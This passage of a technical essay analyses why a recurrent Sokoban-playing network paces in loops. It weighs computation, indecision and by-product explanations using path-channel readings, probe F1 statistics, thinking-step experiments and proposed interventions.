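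For long-term channels, this is good evidence that paths collapse because negative values spread into them. It doesn't show how often a negative value at a wall makes a path collapse, because the researchers only chose cases where an activation had already fallen. They also didn't count how often a better plan followed. A plausible explanation for the lower rate in short-term channels is that negative values there also take part in the competition between directions and in avoiding positions from which a box can't be moved. So when a short-term plan suddenly weakens, we can't assume that the network has met a dead end, because it may only have chosen between two good routes.

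The idea of marking dead ends with negative values goes back to an earlier FAR.AI project, described in the Alignment Forum post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*. The network in that project solved mazes by filling them in from the dead ends. If all the filled branches at a junction were negative, it made the junction negative too and kept filling, but a single positive branch made the junction positive. The Sokoban network has separate values for each direction at a junction, so if one direction fails, another can replace it.

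### When more ticks do not help

Some plans do not improve however long the network runs. The researchers enlarged the backtracking level to 40 × 40 squares, and after 50 steps DRC(3,3) hadn't connected the box to the target. Activation fades as a path gets longer, and the network couldn't extend the plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training on 10 × 10 boards had probably made the kernels only as strong as boards of that size require. When the researchers multiplied the weights that act on the hidden states by 1.2, the activation travelled further and the network solved the level.

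A factor of 1.4 was too large. Part of the plan got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, while the activations of other squares changed rapidly and at random. Rapid change in the activations is therefore not a reliable sign that the plan is improving.

Extra ticks also do little once a plan is complete. As soon as one route connects a box to a target, the winner-takes-all mechanism strengthens it and suppresses its rivals, even if one of them would have been shorter. The researchers demonstrated this on a level with two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. They wrote most of both routes into the network's starting activations, leaving the network two squares to fill in on each. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with higher activation, and the network chose it. When they left three squares on the longer route and two on the shorter, the network chose the shorter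 one.

The shorter route normally connects first, so the network usually finds short solutions. But the strength of a path doesn't measure its length, even though the training reward penalized the agent for every step. This narrows the computation account. More time can help the network complete a plan or replace a failed one, but nothing in the mechanism suggests that the network uses the time to compare finished plans and pick the most efficient.

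### What changes when the agent moves

The box plan influences the agent's steps through the agent-path channels. The agent has to stand on the square above a box to push it down, so one kernel copies the activation of a box-down channel into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels also have extension kernels, which build the walk from the agent to the box, and stopping signals at the agent and at the boxes. The next-action channels then pick out the direction that is active at the agent's own square. The researchers found the forget gate $f$ to be important only in this last step, where it lets the signal for the next move build up.

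After the agent makes a move, the network has to delete it from the plan. On the small board, the first push takes the box from b2 to b3 and leaves the agent on b2. The network receives the new picture at tick 0 of the next step. Many encoder kernels that feed the path channels respond to the agent or a box with the opposite sign to the plan, so the new picture cancels the activation for the move just made, "right" at b2. Backward extension from b3 could restore that activation, but the stopping signals at the new positions prevent this.

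Deleting one push can also release another. Suppose one box will cross b3 to the right and a second box will then cross it downwards. The long-term "down" channel feeds the $o$ gate of a short-term "down" channel throughout, but while "right" is active at b3 in the short term, it keeps the $j$ gate of that short-term "down" channel near zero. New content enters the cell state only as $i \odot j$, so almost none enters until "right" is deleted.

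After the first box has left b3, the network deletes "right" there and the inhibition ends. The $j$ gate opens, and "down" passes into the short-term channel. The same pattern appears in an average over many squares where a box left to the right and a later push went down. Once the short-term channel is active, the long-term activation for the second push fades for every direction except up, where it stays on.

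### What an idle step leaves to the recurrence

While the agent paces, the boxes, walls and targets all stay in place. No push is completed, so the network has no finished push to delete and no later push is released into the short-term channels. Any change in the box-path channels should therefore come mainly from the network's continuing computation, as it extends paths, erases failed ones and chooses between directions.

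By contrast, the agent-path channels would have to change at every step of a loop, even if the plan for all the boxes were complete and fixed. Each step removes one planned step and changes where the walk to the next box starts.

| | Thinking step | Step in a pacing loop |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the board | Identical | Only the agent has moved |
| Box-path channels | Change only through recurrence | Change mainly through recurrence |
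| Agent-path channels | Change only through recurrence | Change in any case, because the agent has moved |

While the agent paces, a change in its planned walk is weak evidence that the network is working on the puzzle, and a change in its planned box pushes is much better evidence.

This evidence is imperfect because some box-path channels also respond to the agent's position. The encoder kernels that start paths in these channels respond to the agent as well as to boxes, and in one box-right channel the $o$ gate receives a positive signal from the agent's square. The researchers also report that moving the agent one square sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, for no reason they could identify. An agent that moves around might therefore end up with a different plan because its position changed, not because it had more time.

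The agent's position can't explain the whole benefit of waiting, since thinking steps help the network even though the agent stays on its square. In a particular loop, we can also rule out position by comparing the box-path channels at the start with those when the agent is back on its starting square and the picture is the same. Any difference must come from what the network has carried over from earlier steps, although the agent's position along the way may have influenced that.

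Some activations also seem to drift with time. The researchers' informal notes on individual channels describe one whose values on the outer walls rise steadily throughout an episode, and another, noted with a question mark, in which a single square may track either elapsed time or expected reward. Adding up all the changes in the hidden state could therefore count drift as progress in the plan. The box-path channels, on squares that a box can reach, give a cleaner measure.

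### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues say they have partially reverse-engineered the network. They suspect that the channels they could not label hold heuristics, rules of thumb that strengthen or weaken a path, and the network seems to use these channels more on difficult levels. They also can't explain why paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every possible direction, or why this happens only when the box and target are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart. Extra time helps most on medium and hard levels, so these gaps in the explanation could matter for pacing.

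The most important gap is in explaining the order in which the agent moves the boxes. Sometimes it pushes one box a few times, turns to a second, and then goes back to the first, which saves walking. The researchers don't know how the network decides when to switch. The known mechanisms plan a path for each box separately. The winner-takes-all mechanism compares directions at a single square, so it can determine which way a box should go but not which of two boxes on different squares should go first.

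An agent could therefore turn round because the network has switched from one box to another, while each box's planned path stays the same. The box-path channels would then show a stable plan throughout the loop, even though the network had not settled on which box to push first. To detect this, researchers would also have to follow the agent-path and next-action channels, and separate a change of destination from the changes that walking causes anyway.

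## Which internal changes would support the computation account, and which would count against it?

According to the computation account, the plan gets better during the loop, and this improvement is why the agent paces. Evidence that the plan merely changes supports neither claim. Almost any result would fit the vague expectation that something happens to the plan, so it helps to work out the predictions of each account before looking at the measurements.

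### Growth, convergence and revision

Let $P_t$ be the set of squares that carry a planned push at step $t$. From one step to the next, the plan can change in three ways:

- *Growth*: more squares carry a planned push, so $|P_{t+1}| > |P_t|$.
- *Convergence*: the map of planned pushes comes to match the pushes that the agent later makes, so the F1 score rises.
- *Revision*: a square still carries a planned push, but in a new direction, for example "down" instead of "right".

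Growth in the plan is the weakest sign that the network used its time well. A path can grow along a route that fails, as in the misleading corridor. Loose fragments also add to the count, so Taufeeque and colleagues use a second measure that counts only unbroken chains of pushes starting from a box. The most important repair may not lengthen the plan at all, as when the network replaces a failing route of two pushes with a working route of two pushes.

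Growth is also hard to compare between pacing and other steps, because the network deletes each push from the plan once the agent has made it, which removes one square. Suppose the network adds two squares on every step. The plan then grows by two squares on a pacing step but by only one on a step with a push, even though the network is planning equally fast. A fair comparison would be between pacing steps and other steps on which the agent walks without pushing.

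Convergence is more informative because it shows when the agent's later behavior took shape. Bush and colleagues started 1,000 episodes with five thinking steps and scored their probes after each of the 15 extra ticks. The score rose, which they interpreted as the plan improving. But a network that settles on a bad plan and follows it also converges. Pacing does make the score easier to interpret, because no box moves during the loop. The correct box labels therefore stay the same throughout, and a rising score can't come from the labels getting easier.

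Revision is the most informative of the three, if we know which plan was replaced. In a level drawn by Bush and colleagues, the plan at first sends a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would block the corridor, so the agent couldn't get to the side it must push from next, or to another box beyond. Within a few ticks, the plan changes to a longer route that works. In another level, the plan at first sends two boxes to the same target, then sends one of them elsewhere.

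Those revisions happened during the first two moves of an episode, so revisions are not unique to pacing. They also don't always improve the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level on which six thinking steps made the agent start with a different box. It then had to double back, and it finished later than it would have without the thinking steps.

The best evidence that the pacing was useful would be the network replacing a failing plan with a working one before the agent pushes anything. Researchers could check this by carrying out the push planned at the start of the loop in a copy of the game, then using an ordinary search program to determine whether the level can still be solved. It makes sense to judge the first push rather than the whole plan, because an unfinished plan isn't necessarily wrong, and the network could have completed it as the agent moved.

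### What each account predicts

| Observation | Computation account | Indecision account | By-product account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality when pacing starts | Poor or unfinished | Possibly good, but with rivals of nearly equal strength | Same as on comparable steps without pacing |
| Rate of improvement, compared with non-pacing steps that start from an equally good plan | Clearly above zero, and at least as fast | Little lasting improvement until one rival wins | Same |
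| Do revisions fall on the boxes pushed next? | Mostly yes | Yes, where the rival routes part, and the old direction keeps coming back | No more than on other steps |
| Does pacing end when the plan settles? | Yes | Yes, or when one rival happens to lead for long enough | No connection |
| Does the next push follow the revised plan? | Yes | It follows whichever rival leads at that moment | As often as at any other time |
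| Would the plan held at the start have failed? | Often | No more often than usual | No more often than usual |

Some of these observations do little to distinguish the accounts. If pacing ends when the plan settles, that counts against the by-product account, but the other two accounts both predict it. The next push will usually follow the current plan whatever causes the pacing, because the box-path channels always steer pushes. A match between push and plan is therefore informative only when the loop has changed the plan.

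The boxes pushed next matter because the network can keep planning while the agent pushes them. If a loop changes only the route of the last box, the network could have made that change while the agent was pushing the first one, so the agent gained nothing by waiting. Cases like the blocked corridor are an exception, because a problem with a later box changes what the agent should do first.

The rate of improvement needs the most care, because a worse plan can improve faster whether or not the agent is pacing. Suppose that every step, pacing or not, removes 5% of the gap between the F1 score and 100%. A plan that starts at 50% then gains 2.5 points on the next step, while a plan that starts at 70% gains 1.5. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted that plans would be worse at the start of cycles and would change faster during them. If the first part of that prediction is right, the second may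 follow even if pacing has no effect. They compared each step of a cycle with a step at the same time in another episode, which does not control for the plans' starting quality.

In its strict form, the computation account doesn't require the plan to improve faster during pacing. A tick may improve the plan by the same amount whether the agent is walking in a circle or towards a box, but the loop adds more ticks before the first push. A faster rate of improvement during pacing, for plans of equal starting quality, would further support the account, since it would suggest that the agent paces when the network can quickly repair something in the plan.

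The best test between the computation and indecision accounts is whether the starting plan would have failed, because an agent can be undecided between two good plans. The training reward gives a rough idea of how often the starting plan would have to fail. A four-step loop multiplies all later reward by 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89. Suppose that only the reward for finishing counted, and that the agent would solve a certain kind of level 80% of the time without a loop. The loop would have to raise this to about 90% to make up for the discount, which means preventing half of the failures. If the agent would solve the level only 40% of the time, the loop would have to raise this to about 45%, preventing one failure in twelve. This estimate ignores the step penalties, and training doesn't guarantee that every habit increases reward. Still, if training favoured loops because they led to better plans, they should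 be concentrated on levels where the starting plan is likely to fail.

### An invented loop

The following board and all its channel values are invented. The outer wall surrounds the twelve squares.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | | agent | | wall |
| **b** | | | box | |
| **c** | | | | target |

The agent can get the box to the target in two pushes, first down while standing on a3 and then right while standing on c2. Pushing it right and then down also seems to work, but the first push would leave the box stuck on b4, with walls above it and to its right. The agent would have to stand inside the wall on a4 to push it down.

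The agent moves from a2 down to b2, then up, down and up again. It then steps right to a3 and pushes the box down. Each time it stands on b2, it could make the fatal push. The table shows the values of the "right" and "down" box-path channels at b3, the box's square, each time the network chooses a move.

| Agent on | Move chosen | Computation: right / down | Indecision: right / down | By-product: right / down |
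|---|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | down | 0.7 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| b2 | up | 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| a2 | down | 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| b2 | up | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| a2 | right (loop over) | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.9 |

On the computation account, the failing plan weakens, the working one replaces it, and the agent then leaves the loop. When the agent first reaches b2, "right" is still the stronger plan, but the agent turns back instead of pushing. This fits the account only if the agent tends to keep walking while its leading plan is weak.

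On the indecision account, every turn coincides with a switch between "right" and "down" as the leading option. "Right" requires the agent to stand on b2, and "down" requires it to stand on a3, which it can reach from b2 only through a2. The loop ends because "down" stays ahead for two moves in a row, but its lead is still only 0.1 and the network has not ruled out the fatal push.

In both cases, a probe that outputs only the leading direction would be wrong at the first reading and right at the last, so its F1 score would rise. Counting revisions would be misleading, because the computation column has one revision and the indecision column has three, none of which settles the direction. To tell computation from indecision, we need to know how large the lead is at every step and whether it lasts.

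The by-product account doesn't require the plan to be finished before the loop begins, as it is in the by-product column. The agent could have started pacing for some other reason while its plan was still forming, and the channels could then go through exactly the values in the computation column. The loop would even have saved the level by accident, since an agent that followed the first plan would have pushed the box into the corner on its second move. No reading of the channels in this one loop could distinguish the two accounts.

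### Patterns that would count against the account

If the box-path channels keep the same values throughout a loop, the network has not used the time to improve the boxes' routes. It might still have changed the order in which it plans to push them, which those channels don't show directly. Order mattered in an example from Taufeeque and colleagues. Without thinking steps, the agent first pushes box C one square, then blocks box B's way while trying to place box A. With thinking steps, it places A first and solves the level. So fixed box-path channels would be strong evidence against the computation account on a level with one box left, and weaker evidence on a level with four.

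If only the agent-path channels changed, that would count against the computation account almost as strongly, because those channels have to change whenever the agent walks. The account could still hold only if they changed more than walking requires, for instance if the planned path now led to a different box.

Rival plans that alternate without settling would favour the indecision account. The alternation would also need explaining, because the winner-takes-all mechanism usually suppresses one of two routes within a couple of moves. Something would have to keep reversing that suppression. The agent's own position might do so, since some box-path channels respond to it.

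If the plan improves no faster during loops than at properly matched steps, the computation account loses some evidence but isn't refuted, for the reason given above. This result would be compatible with the by-product account. Improvement close to zero during loops would count much more strongly against the computation account.

Pacing that continues after the plan is complete would also count against the account, except for the moves needed to finish the current cycle. An agent that is two squares from its starting point when the plan settles may need two more moves to get back, but further cycles would be hard to explain as planning. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the agent cycles until the time limit once a level has become unsolvable, which is one clear case of cycling with nothing left to plan. Any count of pacing should separate those cycles from the ones before the first push.

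A single loop of any of these kinds would prove little, because the FAR.AI researchers accept that some cycles are accidental. But if supporters of the computation account can call every loop that doesn't fit the account an accident, no loop could count against it. They need to state in advance what share of loops should show a lasting revision before the next push, and how much larger that share should be than on ordinary walks of the same length.

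### Why a correlation leaves the cause open

If plans do change more during pacing than at well-matched steps, any of three explanations could account for the correlation. An unfinished plan may have made the agent pace, and the extra time may then have improved the plan. The changes in the plan may instead have come first and made the agent turn around. Or some feature of a difficult level may both disrupt the agent's walking and slow its planning.

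Probes alone can't resolve this, because a network needn't use the information that a probe finds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments that show this in language-processing networks. In one, researchers trained networks on data where a linguistic property was the same in every example and so couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property. In another, researchers removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations. Some properties that probes had predicted well mattered little to the model's predictions.

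Edits to the Sokoban network's plan have already shown that the plan controls which way the agent pushes boxes. The dispute is about whether the plan's quality also influences whether the agent paces, and the first effect can exist without the second.

Belinkov also points out that researchers have hardly studied how the choice of data for a probe affects its results. This matters here because the FAR.AI box probe's training data excluded the first five steps of each episode, when most cycles begin. If early activations differ from later ones, the probe will misread early plans, and its score will rise as the activations become more like its training data. Comparing steps at the same point in the episode reduces the problem. Reading the path channels directly requires no trained probe, which follows Belinkov's advice to use methods without trained parameters where possible.

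To settle the direction of cause, researchers would have to change the plan and see what happens to the pacing. At the start of a loop, they could overwrite the box-path channels with plans that differ in two respects, whether the plan is complete and whether it has a rival:

| Plan written into the channels | Computation account | Indecision account | By-product account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, no rival | Pacing stops | Pacing stops | No effect |
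| Unfinished, no rival | Pacing continues | Pacing stops | No effect |
| Two complete plans, equally strong | Little pacing | Pacing continues | No effect |

Writing in only a complete plan wouldn't distinguish the computation account from the indecision account, but the other two edits could. The computation account's prediction of "little pacing" for two complete plans is the least secure, because a supporter could say that choosing between them is also computation. But on that account, the computation is supposed to improve the plan, and choosing between two complete plans wouldn't improve either one.

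A second intervention would test whether the improvement matters. At the end of a loop, when the agent sees the same picture as at the start, researchers could restore the old box-path values and leave the rest of the memory alone. If the agent starts to pace again, the state of the plan probably caused the pacing. If it moves on but fails levels that it otherwise solves, the change made during the loop was useful. If neither happens, the change in the plan had little effect. Replacing loops with thinking steps, as Taufeeque and colleagues did, can't test this, because the thinking steps give the network the same amount of time.

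Either intervention could fail for technical reasons. An edit to one square soon fades, so researchers would have to edit whole routes and perhaps repeat the edit at every step. They would also need control edits of the same size that don't represent a plan, because a random disturbance might stop an agent from pacing just as easily.

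## What happens to the plan while the network paces of its own accord?

While the agent paces, the network's plan gets longer and moves closer to what the agent will later do. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score rises by about one percentage point with each step of a loop, compared with 0.6 points on other steps at the same stage of an episode. Taufeeque and colleagues made this comparison and, in the path-channel paper, cite it as a sign that the network paces when it needs more computation. The plan probably does improve during loops, but it is much less clear that pacing makes it improve faster, because plans are worse when a loop begins and a worse plan has more room to improve.

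### Steps inside and outside loops

The researchers paired each step in a cycle with a step at the same point in another episode, where the agent was not in a cycle. For example, a fourth move spent pacing on one level was paired with a fourth move on another level. Timing matters because plans improve over the first moves of most episodes, which is also when most cycles begin. If the researchers had drawn the comparison steps from whole episodes, pacing could have seemed to improve the plan merely because it happened early.

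They also made the comparison on medium levels, taking the other steps from levels without a cycle at those steps and matching the distribution of times between the two groups.

| | Steps in a cycle | Comparison steps |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score at the start, hard levels | 51.13% | 68.13% |
| Change in F1 per step, hard levels (points) | 0.96 ± 0.15 | 0.60 ± 0.15 |
| Growth of the plan per step, hard levels (squares) | 2.03 | 1.37 |
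| Change in F1 per step, medium levels (points) | 1.40 ± 0.06 | 0.84 ± 0.04 |

The result for medium levels is more secure than the result for hard levels. The medium difference is 0.56 points, nearly eight times its combined margin of error (0.07, if the two errors are independent). The hard difference is 0.36 points, only 1.7 times its margin of 0.21. The medium levels are also a cleaner test of the probe. The researchers trained it on hard levels, so its training data may include some of the levels in the hard comparison, but it includes none of the medium levels.

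Individual steps vary widely around these averages. On medium levels the two distributions overlap, so many pacing steps improve the plan less than many comparison steps do. If the average covers all 13,702 cycles on those levels, it includes at least 27,404 steps, because each cycle takes at least two. For an average over that many steps to have a margin of error of 0.06 points, the changes on single steps must typically vary by roughly five points or more. If both groups had a bell-shaped spread of five points, a random pacing step would improve the plan more than a random comparison step only about 53% of the time.

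An average also can't show whether the plan improves slightly on nearly every step or stays the same for most of the loop and then improves suddenly when the network replaces a failed route. The slides by Taufeeque and colleagues describe the agent as "waiting for the eureka moment", which suggests a sudden improvement, but the averages don't support that over a gradual one.

### How far a loop takes the plan

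At 0.96 points per step, a six-step loop on a hard level would raise the F1 score from about 51% to 57%, still 11 points below the average score at the start of the comparison steps. Loops of ordinary length therefore don't turn a typical bad plan into a typical good one, although the small average gain could include some levels where the loop was decisive.

Six steps at 2.03 squares each add about 12 squares to the plan, but the agent will probably not push boxes off most of them, so the growth figure likely overstates how much the plan improves. Suppose the agent will later push boxes off 25 squares, and the probe marks 15 squares at the start of the loop, 10 of them correctly. The F1 score is then 50% (twice 10, divided by 15 + 25). After the loop adds 12 squares, the probe marks 27. For the score to rise by 5.8 points, the number of correct squares has to go from 10 to about 14.5, which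 means fewer than five of the 12 new squares would be right.

The numbers of squares in this example are invented, but the share depends little on them. The share does depend on two assumptions, that the F1 score leaves out squares labelled "never" and that growth means newly marked squares. If growth includes loose fragments that have joined a box's path, fewer squares are new.

### A worse plan has more to gain

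When a cycle begins on a hard level, the F1 score is 48.9 points short of 100%. When a comparison step begins, it is only 31.9 points short. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the gains directly. The following adjustment uses their averages but is not in their paper. It divides each gain by the room that was left:

$$\frac{0.96}{48.9} \approx 2.0\%, \qquad \frac{0.60}{31.9} \approx 1.9\%.$$

Each step removes about a fiftieth of the remaining gap, whether in a loop or outside one. If the comparison plans had started as low as the pacing plans and improved at the same proportional rate, they would have gained 0.92 points per step. Starting quality would then account for 0.32 of the 0.36-point difference between the two groups.

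Plan growth follows the same pattern:

| Hard levels | Pacing | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the starting F1 score and 100% (points) | 48.9 | 31.9 | 1.53 |
| Improvement per step (points) | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Growth per step (squares) | 2.03 | 1.37 | 1.48 |

One reason to expect this is that the network grows paths from boxes and targets in parallel, so a plan with four unfinished routes can grow in about twice as many places at once as a plan with two. The plan with four would add more squares per step even if the agent were walking straight to its first box.

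The same explanation could work for the medium levels. Improvement there is 1.67 times as fast during cycles, so the starting gap would have to be about 1.67 times as large. For example, starting scores of 58% for cycles and 75% for other steps would be enough.

The higher speed is therefore weak evidence that pacing itself makes the network plan faster. But the near-equal proportional rates are compatible with the claim that the agent paces when its plan is poor. The network could close a fiftieth of the gap on every step of every episode, and training could have given the agent a habit of walking in circles whenever the gap was large. The strict form of the computation account requires only this.

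The stronger claim could still be true. The reported proportional rates are 2.0% ± 0.3 and 1.9% ± 0.5, so pacing steps could still be moderately faster or slower. A better argument for the claim is that the levels on which the agent paces are probably harder than the others, and mistakes in a plan for a hard level should take longer to correct. If the network keeps up the same proportional rate on harder levels, something about the pacing steps may be helping it.

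The adjustment could also make pacing look better than it is, because it assumes that the score could reach 100%. The box probe's overall F1 score was 86.4%, measured on medium levels. If that is the ceiling, the gaps shrink to 35.3 and 18.3 points, and the proportional rates become 2.7% for pacing and 3.3% for the comparison steps, which would make pacing slower. Adjusting averages can't settle whether it is. The researchers would have to compare pacing steps with other steps that start from the same score, say between 50% and 55%, and see whether any difference remains.

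The 17-point difference at the start is the more striking result. The computation account predicts it, but there are other possible causes because the researchers matched steps by time, not by level. Hard levels usually need longer solutions, and a probe has more trouble predicting distant pushes. DRC(3,3) also fails 57% of the hard levels, and after a fatal mistake its later pushes may follow no sensible plan, so even a good plan made at the start would score badly against them. A hard level could therefore both lower the F1 score and make the agent walk in a loop, without the poor plan causing the loop.

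The indecision account can also explain the low starting score, because a good route counts as wrong if the network later drops it for another. So the 51% average doesn't show how many of the starting plans would have failed.

### Ordinary steps use up part of the plan

The correct box labels stay fixed during a loop, except possibly in a few long loops that may include pushes. An ordinary step may be a push, which changes the labels and removes a square from the plan. Loop steps and ordinary steps therefore differ both in what the network is doing and in what the score measures.

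Executing a push can lower the F1 score even when the plan is no worse. Suppose the agent will push boxes off 20 squares and the probe marks 20 squares, 14 of them correctly, for a score of 70%. The agent then makes one of the correctly predicted pushes, and the network deletes it from the plan. Now 13 of 19 marked squares are correct, and the score falls to 68.4% because the same six errors make up a larger share of the marked squares.

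With these invented numbers, each push causes a drop of 1.6 points. If between a fifth and a quarter of the comparison steps were pushes, this effect alone would produce the whole 0.36-point difference on hard levels. With 30 squares instead of 20, about a third of the steps would have to be pushes. One push in every four or five moves seems plausible, although many of the comparison steps come from the start of an episode, when the agent is often still walking to a box.

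Pushes are less likely to explain the growth figures. Each push removes one square, so two thirds of the comparison steps would have to be pushes to account for the difference of 0.66 squares. That seems too many for the beginning of an episode, though growth remains the weakest sign of a better plan.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction. As the agent works through a level, fewer pushes remain and they are closer in time, and the probe predicts near pushes better than distant ones. This favors the comparison steps, so the true advantage of pacing could be larger than it looks. The two effects may roughly cancel, because Taufeeque and colleagues found no improvement over an episode in the plans of the ResNet, which has no memory but whose labels change in the same way. Changing labels are therefore less likely to explain the whole difference for DRC(3,3), though the ResNet result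 covers whole episodes and the pacing comparison mostly covers the first moves.

None of this affects the pacing figure itself. Because the labels are fixed, a gain of 0.96 points per step has to come from a change in what the probe reads. The doubt is about the 0.60 points it is compared with, and comparison steps without pushes would remove that doubt.

### A probe trained on later steps

The probe may misread early plans because its training data left out the first five steps of each episode. According to slides by Taufeeque and colleagues, cycles start at a median of step 4 and a mean of step 8.3. If steps are counted from zero, at least half of the cycles begin within the excluded steps.

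A typical loop also crosses the end of that period. If the agent starts a six-step loop at step 4, five of the six steps fall in the range the researchers trained the probe on. The F1 score could then rise during the loop even if the plan stayed the same.

If the probe's error depends only on the time step, comparing the groups at the same steps removes it from the difference between them, but not from the 0.96 points. That figure is therefore the most exposed to this error, although it is the safest from the problem of changing labels. The error may also differ between the groups. At step 3 of an easy level, the plan may already be nearly finished and the activations may look much like those in the training data, while on a level where the agent is pacing, the plan may still be fragments of a kind that the training data hardly included. The probe would do worse on the second level and appear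 to catch up faster.

Evidence from forced waiting makes it unlikely that the whole rise is an error of the probe. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network thinking steps at the start of an episode, the F1 score, the number of marked squares and the total length of the chains that start from boxes all rose. With six thinking steps, the agent also solved 81.3% of the medium levels, up from 76.6%, which a more accurate probe would not explain. Bush and colleagues also saw their own probes' scores rise during thinking steps in a separately trained network.

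The comparison with thinking steps is limited, though, because the experimenters imposed the waiting on every level, including those where the agent would never have paced. It does show that the network can improve its plan in the first few steps of an episode, and that the probe detects at least some of this improvement. The 4.7-point gain in solved levels from this waiting is a net figure, since the agent newly solved 6.87% of the levels and failed 2.23% that it had solved before. In half of all levels, the reward was identical with and without the six steps. Nobody has published the corresponding breakdown for loops the agent chose itself.

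The researchers could easily check how much the missing training steps matter by retraining the probe on whole episodes and repeating the comparison. They could also score only cycles that begin after step five. The mean start of 8.3 is well above the median, which implies that some cycles begin much later. But in some late cycles the agent has already ruined the level, so the researchers would need a search program to find and exclude those.

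### One loop followed step by step

The paper follows the plan through a self-chosen loop in one case, the hand-drawn level with one box and two equally good paths. There, Taufeeque and colleagues used the probe for the agent's movement rather than the box probe. As the agent took its three steps to the right, the planned walk grew towards the box, and it connected after the third step. The agent then turned round and took the path on the left.

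This somewhat supports the idea that planning continues during a loop, since a path that was incomplete at the start was complete by the time the agent turned. But the box needed only a single push, so the loop can't have repaired a bad route for the box. The network lacked either a finished path to the box or a decision between two such paths.

The description doesn't make clear which path connected after the third step. If it was the left one, the agent turned to follow its first complete plan. If it was the right one, the agent abandoned a plan just as it became complete, which would be hard to explain on the computation account. The published picture shows the sum of the probe's predictions over all the steps, so both paths are visible but not the order in which they appeared.

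The probes also have trouble detecting rival plans. In the same paper, the researchers could not find several plans represented at once, or anything that would decide between them, although both later showed up in the path channels. So they measured the plan during pacing with a method that had missed the competition between plans that the indecision account depends on.

### Path channels during pacing

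Neither the papers on this network nor the slides report reading the box-path channels during the agent's own loops, which would be the obvious next step. The first version of the pacing paper, by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, counted and replaced cycles but did not measure the plan, which the later version did with probes. The path-channel paper examines how plans form, compete and fail, but it mentions pacing only as an earlier result, and the slides present pacing only as behavior. None of these sources counts how often the network revises a planned push during a loop. Someone may have done this work without publishing it widely, but for now the main evidence on self-chosen pacing is the probe averages.

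The measurement would need little beyond what FAR.AI has already released. The network and the levels are public, and the path-channel paper lists which channels represent each direction. The 13,702 cycles on medium levels are enough to estimate the share with a revision to within about one percentage point.

1. Select cycles of fewer than ten moves that begin before the agent has pushed any box. This leaves only walking, and it removes loops on levels that the agent has already made unsolvable.
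2. At every tick, record the strength of each direction at the square of each box and along its planned route. Keep separate records for the short-term and long-term channels, and correct for each channel's shift and sign.
3. For each box, calculate the lead of the strongest direction over the next. A revision occurs when a different direction takes the lead. It counts as lasting if that direction stays ahead until the agent pushes the box.
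4. Compare the channels at the start of the loop with the channels when the agent has returned to the same square.
5. Do the same for walks without pushes of the same length, at the same time in other episodes, which start with a similar F1 score and a similar lead.

The path-channel paper's test on 512 levels identifies dead ends by a sudden fall in a planned square's activation next to a negative value. Applying the same rule to loops would identify failing routes, and the new direction's lead would show whether something had replaced them. The rule would work best on the long-term channels, where a sudden fall is less ambiguous.

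Lining up the loops by their last step instead of their first would also help, because the average of 0.96 points per step is the same whether the plan improves suddenly or steadily. If the network works towards a sudden solution, the large changes should cluster just before the agent leaves the loop, whereas if it improves the plan by a fiftieth of the gap on every step, the changes should be spread evenly.

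We could start with the four-box level on which thinking steps made the agent skip its walk up and down and play the same solution. If the route for the first box was already complete and had no close rival before the agent's first move, the network didn't need the walk to plan that route. If the route was missing or had a close rival, we could use the channels to find the move on which this changed.

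## Does an unsettled plan cause the pacing, and does settling it end it?

The most direct evidence that an unsettled plan causes pacing comes from a single hand-drawn level, where Taufeeque and colleagues removed the agent's detour by editing its planned path. Their larger experiments change the time the network has or the penalty for waiting, but do not edit the plan. They show that waiting can replace most loops, but they do not show what the waiting achieves.

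### Time given in advance

Giving DRC(3,3) six thinking steps at the start of each medium level removed about 75% of the cycles that normally begin in the first five moves. The picture of the board is the same before and after these steps, so they can only affect the network's memory. This counts against two versions of the by-product account. Waiting shouldn't reduce the loops if the network simply handles certain positions badly, since the position stays the same, or if the loops come from a fixed amount of randomness in the choice of moves. Randomness could still matter when two moves are almost equally strong, but then the network's indecision is part of the cause.

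The agent may still pace simply because the network's first few outputs are unreliable, but later cycles are harder to explain this way. At least half of all cycles begin at step 4 or later, when the network has already run 12 ticks.

Extra thinking steps also removed more than 60% of the early cycles of DRC(1,1). Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference from 75% to accidental cycles. But each thinking step gives DRC(1,1) only one layer of computation, compared with nine for DRC(3,3), so it may have had too few steps. If more steps removed more of its cycles, those additional cycles would not have been accidental.

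### Loops replaced by waiting

The researchers also replaced each of DRC(3,3)'s N-move cycles with N thinking steps, starting where the cycle began. A cycle returns the board to its starting state, so the board is the same after the thinking steps as it would have been after the cycle, and only the network's memory can differ.

In 82.39% of cases, the agent started no new cycle in the N moves after the waiting. This is the source of the statement in Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 post that 82% of cycles "disappeared". In at least 60% of levels, the agent's moves after the waiting matched its moves after its own loop for 30 steps or more.

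The two measures can disagree, as in this invented example of a four-step loop after which the agent originally walked to box A:

| What the agent does after four thinking steps | No new cycle within four moves | Same trajectory as after its own loop |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to box A | Yes | Yes |
| Walks to box B | Yes | No |
| Makes a second loop, as it originally did, then walks to box A | No | Yes |
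| Makes a second loop that it did not originally make | No | No |

The 60% figure usually rests on a stricter test, because the agent has to repeat 30 moves exactly rather than just avoid a loop for a few moves. It is also a percentage of levels, while the 82% figure is a percentage of cycles.

The agent usually follows the same trajectory after waiting as after walking a loop, so a loop's effect doesn't seem to depend on the agent's changing position. But this match doesn't show that the network needed the extra time. If its plan was complete before the loop, the agent would play the same solution whether it looped, waited, or did neither.

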